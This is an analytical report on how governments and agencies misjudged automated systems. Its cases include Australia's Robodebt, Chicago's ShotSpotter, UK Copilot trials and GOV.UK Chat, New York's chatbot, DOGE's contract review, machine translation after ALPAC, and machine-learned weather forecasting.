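The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Mortgage Business, a trade publication, reported that it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Not everyone paid, but according to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and in 2020 it reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, presumably using a broader definition.

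The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by former judge Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. Holmes called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism" that was "neither fair nor legal", the broadcaster SBS reported. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she had expected to learn how such a "patently unreliable methodology" became part of government debt collection, and was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

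### Was Robodebt a mistaken belief at all?

Officials had plenty of warning before the scheme began. In January and February 2015, the Department of Social Services told Human Services that it was concerned about the need for new legislation. According to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, the social services minister, Scott Morrison, agreed on 20 February that officials should develop the proposal, and signed a document that mentioned that the law might need to change. The version that later went to Cabinet did not disclose that the scheme would use averaging, and the Royal Commission found it misleading.

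Robodebt was a budget measure meant to bring in money, which explains why officials kept averaging incomes better than a mistaken belief does. An official who had been warned that averaging was illegal could still have thought it roughly accurate, but anyone who tried the calculation for a student with a summer job would have seen the problem. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* also notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected averaging while the scheme continued.

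If the ministers in Cabinet relied on the proposal, they may have mistakenly believed that the government had a dependable way to find overpayments. Their own officials had left out how the method worked, and so would have helped to create that belief.

The department could have tested the method at little cost during the 2015 pilot by checking a few hundred of the averaged debts against payslips or bank records and counting how many were correct. Instead, the scheme continued until late 2019, when the Federal Court found it unlawful.

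### What did Chicago's gunshot alerts detect?

A person checked every ShotSpotter alert before Chicago police acted on it, but that person worked for the vendor. ShotSpotter, made by a company now called SoundThinking, uses microphones around a city to pick up bangs. An algorithm flags sounds that might be gunfire and locates them using the time and direction of their arrival at each sensor. A company employee then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police, who respond as they would to a gun crime in progress.

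The company advertised 97 percent accuracy, but it assumed an alert was correct unless the police told it otherwise. An officer who finds an empty street can't tell whether someone set off a firework or fired a gun and left, and has little reason to report an error. The US Army had made the same kind of assumption about Patriot's interceptions in 1991.

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), a report by the city's Office of Inspector General, examined the outcomes officers recorded for all 50,176 alerts that police answered between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded a crime that probably involved a gun in 4,556 cases, or 9.1 percent of all the alerts and 10.9 percent of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome. The office could match only 2.1 percent of alerts to a report that officers had stopped someone, and officers found a gun in fewer than two in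 ten of those stops.

SoundThinking replied in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the audit wrongly assumes a high number of false alerts, and that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire. The second point is circular, because the dispute is over whether the alerts are correct. The first is stronger, because people can fire into the air, miss or pick up their shell casings, so a real shot may leave nothing for officers to find. The 9 percent figure includes only alerts with evidence of a gun crime, so the share that were gunshots could be much higher.

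The number of false alerts could be anywhere from about 1,500, if 97 percent of the alerts were right, to about 45,600, if only those backed by evidence were right. To narrow that range, testers would have to fire guns and set off fireworks at times and places unknown to the company's reviewers, then count the mistakes. Police records could not provide the answer, and the Inspector General's office complained that the department's record-keeping was obstructing "a meaningful analysis" of the technology, as PBS reported.

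Even a perfect detector might not have done what the city wanted. The audit cites a study of St. Louis in which police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80 percent after the sensors were installed, with no significant reduction in crime. Another study, of 68 large metropolitan counties, found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. The alerts did affect how some Chicago officers treated people. In written reports on stops, officers sometimes mentioned the general volume of alerts in an area instead of a particular alert. If many alerts were false, those officers were treating the detector's errors as evidence about a neighbourhood.

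Chicago installed gunshot detectors in 2003 and later judged them too expensive and ineffective. In 2012 the police superintendent said the technology had improved "dramatically". In 2018 the city signed a three-year, $33 million contract, adopting the terms of a contract in Louisville instead of holding its own competitive tender. The police asked for an extension in November 2020, nine months before the contract was due to end, and the city granted it the next month.

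The police and the emergency office could have done the Inspector General's analysis before that request. The audit's monthly counts show that from January through October 2020, police answered 27,493 alerts and recorded a probable gun crime after 2,668 of them, or 9.7 percent. Calculating that rate did not require access to the algorithm. In May 2021 the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, published a similar analysis of the city's data and found that 86 percent of responses had produced no criminal case report.

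The city kept ShotSpotter for three more years after the audit. Mayor Brandon Johnson, elected in 2023 after promising to drop it, ended the service in September 2024. The city still had no independent measurement of how many alerts had been triggered by gunshots.

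## What did governments and judges expect from text-generating AI?

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar products, write text on almost any subject, whereas MiDAS and ShotSpotter each produced only one kind of output. Their wrong answers usually read as smoothly as their right ones. Since 2023, governments have used them to draft civil servants' emails, answer the public's questions and sort contracts, and court staff have used them to draft orders. Officials mostly hoped to save time, but they differed a great deal in how hard they looked for errors.

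### Where the 26 minutes came from

In the last three months of 2024, 20,000 British government employees tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It ran on models from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), a report by the Government Digital Service, which organised the trial, put the average time saved at 26 minutes a day per participant, or about 13 working days a year. A minister called the findings "eye-opening" and the methodology "robust" in a written statement to the UK Parliament (2025).

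Analysts estimated the time savings from a survey, without timing users' work. Near the end of the trial, the survey asked users how much time Copilot saved them on an average day and offered ranges from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged the results. The report describes the savings as self-reported.

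The 7,115 people who answered the survey were probably keener on Copilot than those who didn't. Only 2 percent of them had never used it, while Microsoft's usage data showed that roughly a fifth of licence holders hadn't used it in the previous 30 days. These are different measures, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people who had stopped using Copilot tended to skip the survey.

One participating department, the Department for Work and Pensions, later tried to improve on this by using a comparison group. *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared the answers of 1,716 Copilot users with those of 2,535 colleagues without a licence, adjusting for job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. But the department had given out licences first come, first served. It also relied on people's own reports, and a comparison group can't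 correct for users who misjudge their own time.

### What happened when researchers watched

The Department for Business and Trade had 1,000 licences in the same trial. For its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), staff kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The analysts then subtracted the time staff had spent on output they didn't use and on tasks they did only because they had Copilot. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to about 36 minutes, and the saving on presentations from 48 minutes to nothing.

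Even after these deductions, the diaries show a saving of roughly 25 minutes per person per working day, close to the national figure. This estimate multiplies the average saving for each kind of task by the number of times people recorded it. The department's staff were therefore not unusually critical. The disagreement appeared when the department's researchers observed staff instead of asking them.

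Eleven people were timed on made-up office tasks, some with Copilot and some without. An analyst marked the results out of 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot (min:sec) | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summarising two reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
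| Writing a short email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |

Each average comes from only two or three people, so a single Excel expert in the wrong group could have reversed the result in the first row. The Department for Business and Trade rightly advises caution about the results. Its conclusion that they follow similar trends to the diaries, and that bias therefore had little effect, is harder to accept. The results support the diaries on summarising, but diarists reported saving about 12 minutes per email, while the observed saving was 13 seconds. On data analysis, diarists reported a substantial saving, but the observed users were slower and less accurate.

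Users' estimates of the time they save differ from observed savings for several reasons. A person who has just used Copilot has to guess how long the task would have taken without it, and never finds out whether the guess was right. Waiting for a machine to write a draft may also feel shorter than writing one. And surveys about time leave out quality. Someone who finishes a slide eight minutes early will report saving eight minutes, even if a colleague later spends twenty minutes fixing the numbers.

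Saved time makes a department more productive only if staff use it to do more or better work. Some interviewees said they had used it for strategic work, others for a training session or a lunchtime walk. Colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any improvement. The department found no robust evidence of a productivity gain. The headline of Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) overstated this finding by saying that the trial had found "no productivity improvement". The evaluators had written that productivity was not a key aim and that they had collected little data on it.

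The department had assigned about 300 of its licences at random, so it could have run a better test by comparing how much work those employees finished with how much similar employees who missed out finished. Neither 26 minutes nor zero is a measurement of the gain, though some of it is probably real, particularly for summarising and drafting.

### Why GOV.UK Chat took more than two years

The Government Digital Service was more demanding with a tool that the public would use. In 2023 it built GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot to answer questions from the hundreds of thousands of pages on the British government's website. The chatbot searches the site for passages relevant to a question and passes them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, reduces made-up claims but doesn't eliminate them. The search may also miss the page that contains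 an important exception, or the model may leave the exception out.

The first pilot with outside users, in late 2023, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Nearly 70 percent of the 157 people surveyed found the answers useful. The unit might have released the chatbot then if it had relied on a survey, as the Copilot trial did. But it also had experts check a sample of answers, and they found the answers less accurate than GOV.UK required. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) also reports that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

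So the unit kept testing, and in November 2024 it offered a version using GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to people who ran businesses, through links on selected pages and a waiting list. The Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes how tax specialists scored the answers and how assessors compared them with reference answers by the site's own writers. More than 10,000 people used this version. In 2025, 641 people took part in a pilot in the GOV.UK phone app. By then the chatbot used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, according to *DSIT*, the Government Digital Service's official record of the tool.

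Besides changing the model, the unit's engineers split long pages into sections, ranked current guidance above old, and added a step that sorts questions by type before the chatbot tries to answer, according to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). A separate check screens each answer before the user sees it. The score rose from 76 percent in the earliest benchmark to 90 percent, but nobody has published how much of the rise came from better models and how much from the engineering.

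The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, and that many of the "inaccurate" answers are correct but incomplete. The chatbot responds to 88 percent of the questions within its scope and declines some that it should be able to answer. If the 90 percent accuracy score applies only to the answers it gives, then out of 100 questions within its scope it answers about 79 accurately and about 9 inaccurately, and leaves 12 unanswered.

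Users hardly seem to have noticed the improvement. In the app pilot, 73 percent found the chatbot useful and 64 percent were satisfied, much the same as in 2023, when it used a model two generations older. The later survey had only 45 responses, too few to rule out a real change of ten points. Still, people who ask a chatbot about a rule usually don't know the rule, so they can't tell whether the answer is right.

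The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that the unit opened GOV.UK Chat to all users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 and monitored it for seven weeks before announcing it in May. During those weeks, 7,800 people asked 15,000 questions. The app had 563,000 registered users by then, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026). The unit had not yet put the chatbot on the main website.

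The 90 percent score comes from the organisation that built the chatbot, and outsiders have done only small checks. In May 2026 LITRG, a British tax charity, asked the chatbot common tax questions and got some wrong answers, which it described in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). When asked about giving a house to a sister, the chatbot said no capital gains tax would be due. The tax office generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so there may well be a bill. When asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay a heating payment, it began with a flat "No", although the answer depends on the person's total income, a condition it mentioned only further down. LITRG thought accuracy on tax was below 90 percent but acknowledged that its sample was small and covered one subject.

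Waiting also had a drawback, because people who couldn't use GOV.UK Chat could still ask an ordinary chatbot about their benefits, and many presumably did. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested general models including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o on more than 22,000 invented questions about government services, and doubted that the public could rely on them for accurate information. The Government Digital Service says its chatbot scores higher than widely used assistants on such questions. If so, releasing an imperfect official chatbot a year earlier might have prevented some mistakes, though the chatbot's own mistakes would have carried the government's name.

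### New York launched first and tested later

New York City released a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023, around the time of the first GOV.UK Chat pilot. The city built it on Microsoft's cloud platform, presumably with a model of the same generation as GOV.UK Chat's. The city opened it to everyone but called it a test version.

The following March, journalists from the non-profit newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY asked the chatbot about city rules. It said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, and it suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three practices are illegal in New York. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

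The journalists chose their questions, so their results don't give an error rate, and the city never published one. But these were ordinary questions for a business owner, and a city lawyer could have tried them in an afternoon. The Associated Press then reported in Offenhartz (2024), *New York City’s AI chatbot*, that the city was leaving the service online. Mayor Eric Adams said his staff would fix the problems and New York would have "the best chatbot system on the globe".

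The city first responded by strengthening its warning. THE CITY (2024) found that the page now told users to double-check every answer and not to treat it as legal advice, but the chatbot still encouraged illegal behaviour. Such a warning protects the city more than the user, because a shopkeeper who has to look up the rule anyway gains little by asking the chatbot. The British pilot had also just found that people discount such warnings when they trust the institution behind the service.

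The city improved some answers and seems to have limited which questions the chatbot would take. Then in March 2025 it expanded the chatbot's scope from business rules to city services in general. That December, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot was still in testing and still didn't give consistently accurate answers. The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving while explaining a $12 billion budget gap. It had cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

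Adams was fairly clearly overconfident. He kept the city's chatbot in service because he expected it to improve, but the city published no measurements of whether it did. He may have been right that chatbots in general would improve, since GOV.UK Chat did.

### Which contracts could veterans do without?

In early 2025 the US government's cost-cutting team, known as DOGE, used a language model to help decide which contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans. President Trump had ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days, and the department had tens of thousands. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at DOGE, wrote a program to sort them. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and published an investigation that June.

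The program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. The model had to label a contract "munchable" if the department could do without it. Its instructions were to keep contracts for direct patient care, and to label as munchable those for work that was several steps removed from care or that the department's own employees could easily do.

A person who knew the department well would struggle to answer that question from that evidence. The opening pages of a federal contract are often forms and standard clauses, and the description of the work may come much later. Those pages don't show whether a hospital in Ohio has a technician who could take over the job. The model had no way to find out, but it still produced a verdict, as instructed.

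ProPublica found that the program had marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. The program also valued more than 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. These errors should have been easy to catch, because the same value appeared over a thousand times and the government keeps its own records of contract values. ProPublica described the models as outdated and inexpensive. A better model would probably have read the values correctly, but it would still have lacked the information to judge what the department could do for itself.

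The department defended the review, saying its staff had checked contracts before cancelling them, to make sure care didn't suffer. Lavingia acknowledged that the program made mistakes and said nobody should simply act on its output. By the time of the investigation, the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list. It is unclear how many it would have kept without the program, so the effect of the errors is uncertain, but the code shows that somebody thought 2,500 words were enough for the model to work with.

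### The judges who didn't know

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers noticed serious errors in them. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals's opinion in a shareholder lawsuit misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and included quotations that did not appear in them. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocking a state law against diversity programmes in schools named people who weren't parties to the case and misquoted the law.

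The judges explained themselves that October in letters to Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee. Neals wrote that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, against the rules of his chambers and the student's university. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said their drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Neither letter included the model version.

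These are weak examples of an official overestimating AI, since neither judge claimed to have relied on it and Neals had banned it. If anyone overestimated it, the staff did. The judges' mistake was to assume that somebody in their offices would check the citations, much as the US Army had assumed that Patriot crews would catch the computer's errors. Neals responded by putting his ban in writing. Wingate introduced a second review of each draft and told staff to attach printouts of the cases it cited, a precaution that works whether a person or an AI wrote the draft.

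The office that administers the federal courts had issued interim guidance that July. The guidance allowed judges and staff to use AI, warned them against delegating core judicial work such as deciding cases, and told them to verify its output. It left detailed rules to individual courts.

A ban would not match how judges now work. In a survey by Northwestern University researchers, reported in 2026, about 60 percent of the 112 federal judges who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and a little over a fifth used one weekly or daily. Most of the roughly 500 randomly selected judges didn't reply, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. Legal research, where invented cases do the most damage, was the most common use.

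### How an old trial becomes a new mistake

Most of these results describe models that their makers have since replaced. The cross-government Copilot trial ended in December 2024, and its report came out in June 2025. The Department for Business and Trade timed its volunteers in February and March 2025 and published in August. The Department for Work and Pensions finished its trial in March 2025 and published in January 2026. An official who cites the Excel result in late 2026 to reject an AI tool for data analysis is relying on three people who used an early-2025 product. The result may have been accurate at the time, but the official could easily be underestimating current models.

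GOV.UK Chat shows how that could have happened. An agency that read the first pilot's findings in January 2024 would have been right to conclude that the chatbot wasn't accurate enough for government guidance. If it had then closed the project and recorded that the chatbot didn't work, the conclusion would have stayed on file after the evidence was out of date. New York's officials may be relying on a similarly outdated conclusion now, because many of them remember a chatbot that couldn't state the minimum wage.

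A newer model doesn't guarantee correct answers either. In 2026 a physician and journalist asked America.gov, the US government's new chatbot, 37 health questions, and it got some of them wrong (Gounder, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). An agency can find out whether it is overestimating or underestimating a model only by repeating the test. The Government Digital Service can do this fairly easily because it has kept a set of real questions with ideal answers, which it can rerun whenever it changes the model. The Copilot surveys provide no comparable test because they recorded only how much time people remembered saving.

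## When did public bodies expect too little of AI?

An agency that keeps trusting an old test result can underestimate a technology for years. US agencies did this with machine translation. They overestimated it for about a decade, then cut most of their funding in the 1960s and did not resume substantial funding for about twenty years. Weather services also doubted that machine learning could rival their physics-based models, but they changed their minds within months of seeing good results.

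### The 250-word translator

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in sentences, and the machine printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The story made the front page of the New York Times.

The program had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, explains how it worked. Each Russian item had at most two English equivalents. The program used code numbers attached to the items to choose which equivalent to print and whether to swap it with its neighbour. The stem *ugl-*, for example, could mean "angle" or "coal". The program printed "angle" if the ending was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*. Another rule turned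 the Russian "general major" into "major general".

Such simple rules were enough because the developers had chosen the sentences. Most of the 60 or so came from organic chemistry and followed a few fixed patterns, such as "They produce starch out of potatoes." None was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause. About 20 sentences on law, politics and other subjects impressed the journalists most, and the developers had written special dictionary entries for these. With a bigger dictionary, the program could have translated more chemistry sentences that followed the same patterns, but not an ordinary page of a Russian chemistry journal.

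The newspapers mentioned how small the experiment was, but they also printed a forecast by Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, that machine translation in important fields might be achieved in "five, perhaps three, years".

After the demonstration, Georgetown got no government support until June 1956, when the National Science Foundation gave it a grant with money from the Central Intelligence Agency. The demonstration was only one reason for the grant. Soviet researchers had by then built their own translation program, which seems to have prompted the grant, and Dostert was a friend of the CIA's director. Hutchins nevertheless thinks the demonstration made good translation look much closer than it was, and that sponsors in the following years were more generous and less questioning than they should have been. After the grant, the Georgetown researchers studied the 1954 method for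 a few months and then abandoned it.

### How ALPAC reached its verdict

By 1964 the agencies funding machine-translation research wanted to know what it was producing, so they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its members included linguists, a psychologist and two former machine-translation researchers who had become disillusioned with the field. *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) summarises the report the committee published in November 1966.

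The committee decided that only practical benefits could justify the research, so it first asked whether the government needed more translations, and found no shortage. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The committee also cited studies suggesting that a scientist could learn to read Russian papers in 200 hours or less, and it suspected that agencies were already translating too many articles that few people would read.

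Nobody had a reliable way to measure the quality of a translation, so the psychologist John Carroll ran an experiment comparing human and machine versions. The committee concluded that readers could decipher most unedited machine output, but that it was slow to read and sometimes wrong. Editors could fix the mistakes, but when Georgetown tried this in 1962, the edited translation took slightly longer than an ordinary human one and cost more. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division took 109 days to produce a document with its machine translation system, mainly because of editing and production, while outside contractors took at least 65 days.

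Human translation cost the agencies between $9 and $66 per thousand words. When comparing this with unedited machine output, the committee included the cost of readers' time and assumed that machine text took twice as long to read. The agency saves on the translator only once, but the extra reading time adds a cost for every reader. To illustrate with invented figures, if the machine saved $20 per thousand words and the extra reading time cost $1 per reader, the machine would be cheaper for fewer than 20 readers and more expensive for more than 20. The committee's own break-even point was also 20 readers.

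The committee used this result to argue for human translators. But by the same arithmetic, unedited machine translation was cheaper for documents with fewer than 20 readers, and the committee had just complained that some translated journals had very few readers. An intelligence office with many reports that one analyst might skim would have been an obvious customer. The committee didn't address this possibility in any of its nine recommendations.

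The committee leaned towards the negative in other places too. It had 22 translators edit machine output. Eight found this harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six found it about the same. The body of the report quoted at length one translator who had saved no time. The committee also printed samples from four current systems beside sentences from 1954 and remarked that the 1954 sentences were more readable. The comparison was unfair because the current systems had been given unprepared scientific text and two of them were still prototypes. The 1954 demonstration had first raised expectations too high, and twelve years later it made systems tested on unprepared text look like a step backwards.

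ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended work on faster human translation, better evaluation methods, and aids such as specialised glossaries. Pierce separately urged the National Science Foundation to provide fairly large-scale support for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers.

Most people remembered only that machine translation had failed. Substantial US funding stopped for about two decades, and researchers learned to keep quiet about their interest in the subject. The decline had begun before ALPAC's report, but the committee seems to have turned it into a long halt. Georgetown had received no funding since 1963, and three other university projects had ended by 1964. A few projects survived the report, including one at the University of Texas that ran until 1975 and restarted in 1978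 with money from the German company Siemens.

### Was ALPAC wrong?

ALPAC was right about the systems it examined. Hutchins, who criticises much of the report, agrees that their output was poor and did not justify the money spent on them.

Whether the committee was wrong about the future depends on what "useful" means. It counted only translation that needed no human editing, and by that standard its pessimism was right for decades. Programs could not translate general text well enough to do without an editor until the neural networks of the 2010s.

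By a looser standard, ALPAC was wrong within four years. In 1970 the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division replaced its old system with Systran, a program by Peter Toma, and used it to translate Russian scientific and technical documents. Toma's earlier company had supplied one of the four samples that ALPAC printed, presumably from a forerunner of Systran. The European Commission acquired Systran in 1976, and its staff edited much of the output. The Commission then had six official languages, which made 30 possible directions of translation. ALPAC's finding that nobody needed machine translation did not apply to the Commission, because ALPAC had considered only the needs of US agencies, mainly for translations from Russian.

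Continued use is weaker evidence than an independent evaluation, because agencies sometimes keep poor systems out of habit. But the Air Force had used machine translation for years before it chose Systran, so it is unlikely to have been fooled by a demonstration.

The committee's good evidence about the programs of 1964 to 1966 was a reason to cut budgets, but readers overcorrected by taking it as evidence about what computers would ever do. The committee also overcorrected by treating any need for editing as failure, because the sponsors had been promised automatic translation. Someone who had never heard Dostert's forecast might have seen the same output as a cheap, rough tool with a few good uses.

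It is hard to say how much harm the overcorrection did. Hutchins believes it held back American work on other languages while Europe and Japan made progress, and that official opinion in the United States only began to recover in the early 1990s. But another decade of generous funding might have produced little, because the methods that eventually worked needed far more computing power and digital text than anyone had in 1970.

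### What weather forecasters expected

Weather services have relied on physics-based computer models since the 1950s. Such a model divides the atmosphere into a grid, uses equations of motion to calculate how conditions at each point will change over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European governments fund jointly, runs one of the best, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS).

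A machine-learned model uses a neural network instead of the equations. Its developers train the network on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its state at one moment. It was controversial whether this could work for the medium range, from a couple of days to a couple of weeks ahead.

Dueben and Bauer (2018), in *Challenges and design choices for global weather and climate models*, describe an early attempt at ECMWF to forecast the weather with a neural network. The network predicted a single quantity, the height at which air pressure falls to about half its sea-level value, at 1,860 points around the globe. For five days it did better than assuming that nothing would change, but no version stayed stable for more than two weeks. Dueben and Bauer called it an open question whether such a system would ever be competitive, and wrote that it would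 be "difficult for these models to compete" in medium-range and longer forecasts.

Three years later, opinion had moved little. *Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning in Weather and Climate Modelling*, by Chantry, Christensen and colleagues, reported on a 2019 workshop in Oxford. The four scientists, one of them from ECMWF, found it "currently difficult to envisage" that machine learning would outperform physics-based models in the medium range. They noted that forecast skill fell after a few days, that neural networks might break physical laws such as the conservation of mass, and that satellites had supplied only tens of thousands of days of good data. The workshop reached no consensus, and its supercomputing specialists were more optimistic.

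In January 2021, ECMWF published a ten-year plan for machine learning. It set 13 milestones, mostly for training, hardware and adding machine learning to the existing system, and none for replacing the forecast model. The plan acknowledged that some weather scientists were "defensive" and saw machine learning as a threat.

These statements were careful, and they described the models of the time correctly. There were also good reasons to distrust more optimistic claims. *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?*, a 2021 review from a German research centre, found that several studies had tested their networks badly by drawing training and test data at random from the same continuous record. A network trained on Monday's and Wednesday's weather has practically been given the answer when it is tested on Tuesday's. The review concluded that nobody could yet say whether machine learning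 would replace most of the forecasting system.

The forecasters were wrong about some of what success would require. Dueben and Bauer thought that a competitive network would need at least as many variables as a physics-based model, and they got much worse results when they tried steps longer than an hour. The models that succeeded used about 13 atmospheric levels and typically six-hour steps, compared with 137 levels and nine-minute steps in the IFS. Neural networks didn't have the same limits as conventional physics-based models, though it was natural to expect them to, since a physics-based model of similar resolution would become unstable with steps that long.

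### The results that changed their minds

ECMWF's *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction*, a history of its own work, says that until 2022 weather centres treated full replacement as a testbed for new methods, not a serious alternative. The first big advance came in February 2022 from Ryan Keisler, an independent researcher whose network outperformed the US weather service's global model. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia released a higher-resolution model. In November the Chinese company Huawei presented Pangu-Weather, the first model whose developers claimed to beat the IFS on most variables. In December Google DeepMind made even broader claims for GraphCast.

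The new models also needed very little computing power to run. *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, the paper on Pangu-Weather, says that a conventional ten-day forecast can take hours on hundreds of supercomputer nodes. ECMWF gives a lower figure for the IFS, about half an hour on 50 nodes. But a trained network needed only a couple of minutes on one graphics chip, and ECMWF estimated that this could cut the energy used for a forecast roughly a thousandfold.

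Technology companies had produced most of these results, and no outside reviewer had checked them yet. Forecasters had two specific doubts. First, the developers had started their forecasts from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that includes observations a live forecast would not yet have had. Second, they worried about blurring, because developers usually train networks to reduce the squared error, which favours vague forecasts. Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns, with equal chances, and raise the wind there by 20 metres per second. A forecast that names one town is exactly right half the time. The other half, it is off by 20 in both towns, for a total squared error of 800, so it averages 400. A forecast that the wind will rise by 10 in both towns is always off by 10 in each, for a total of 200, so it scores better even though that outcome cannot happen.

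ECMWF tested these objections in early 2023. It became the first weather centre to run the outside models live, starting them from the same data as its own forecasts, and published the results on its public charts. Both effects were real, but neither accounted for the improvement. This independent evaluation was unusually convincing because ECMWF had not built the models and had spent decades developing their main rival.

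That summer ECMWF began a four-year project to build its own machine-learned systems, and it had a first version running by October. On 25 February 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) became operational, alongside the IFS. A second version, which produces many forecasts at once to show how uncertain they are, followed in July. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, compared the two approaches:

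| Medium-range forecasts | AIFS compared with the IFS |
|---|---|
| Most measures | Errors typically 5 to 15 percent lower |
| Rain and snow | About 10 percent better, worth half a day to a day of extra warning |
| Position of tropical cyclones | Substantially smaller errors |
| Strength of tropical cyclones | Generally larger errors, because AIFS makes storms too weak |

ECMWF built both systems, so this comparison is less independent than the 2023 one. A committee that advises ECMWF on behalf of its member states reviewed the results and agreed that machine learning did better on many measures. It added that AIFS performed about as well as several other machine-learned models.

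The developers have corrected some of the faults that forecasters predicted. Physical consistency was a common worry, and *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that building physical limits into the output substantially improved rain forecasts. On 12 May 2026 ECMWF (2026) launched AIFS v2, which added forecasts of waves and snow cover, both better than those of the newly upgraded IFS. But in ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, the new ensemble version scored worse than its predecessor in one comparison, especially in the Arctic. When ECMWF started both versions from the same upgraded data, the new training helped.

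Events unlike any in the training data remain a problem for AI weather models. When researchers at the University of Chicago removed the strongest tropical cyclones from a model's training data, it could not predict storms that strong. It can do better if the data includes similar events from elsewhere. Experimental versions of AIFS predicted record rain around Dubai in April 2024 well in advance, though, like the IFS, they underestimated the amount.

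ECMWF also still uses a physics-based system to turn scattered observations into a complete starting picture of the atmosphere, and such systems produced the data on which AIFS was trained. Its experimental network that forecasts directly from observations was still less accurate than the IFS in 2025. Forecasters who doubted that a network could win at the forecasting step were wrong, but the 2021 review had asked about replacing the whole chain from observations to forecast, and its doubts have not been fully answered.

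### Why the second correction was so much faster

In about two and a half years, ECMWF went from a ten-year plan with no milestone for replacing its model to a project for building a replacement. *Inductive biases in deep learning models for weather prediction* (2023) reports that many experts had thought the existing models too strong to compete with. They had several advantages over the agencies of the 1960s in discovering their mistake.

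Anyone could try to build an AI weather model, because the ERA5 data were public. *WeatherBench* (2020), released by a group that included an ECMWF scientist, added a standard set of training data and a common test. Keisler, who had no affiliation with a weather centre or a technology company, could therefore build a model that beat a national weather service's. Machine translation research was much harder to pursue independently. In 1954 IBM rented out the computer used for the Georgetown demonstration at $15,000 a month, and few groups could continue without government money, so hardly anyone was left to prove the agencies wrong once they lost interest.

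Forecasters had also long agreed on how to score a forecast. GraphCast's developers modelled their evaluation on ECMWF's scorecard, so ECMWF staff could read the results in familiar terms. ALPAC had to devise its own test of translation quality, and people could reasonably dispute what the results meant.

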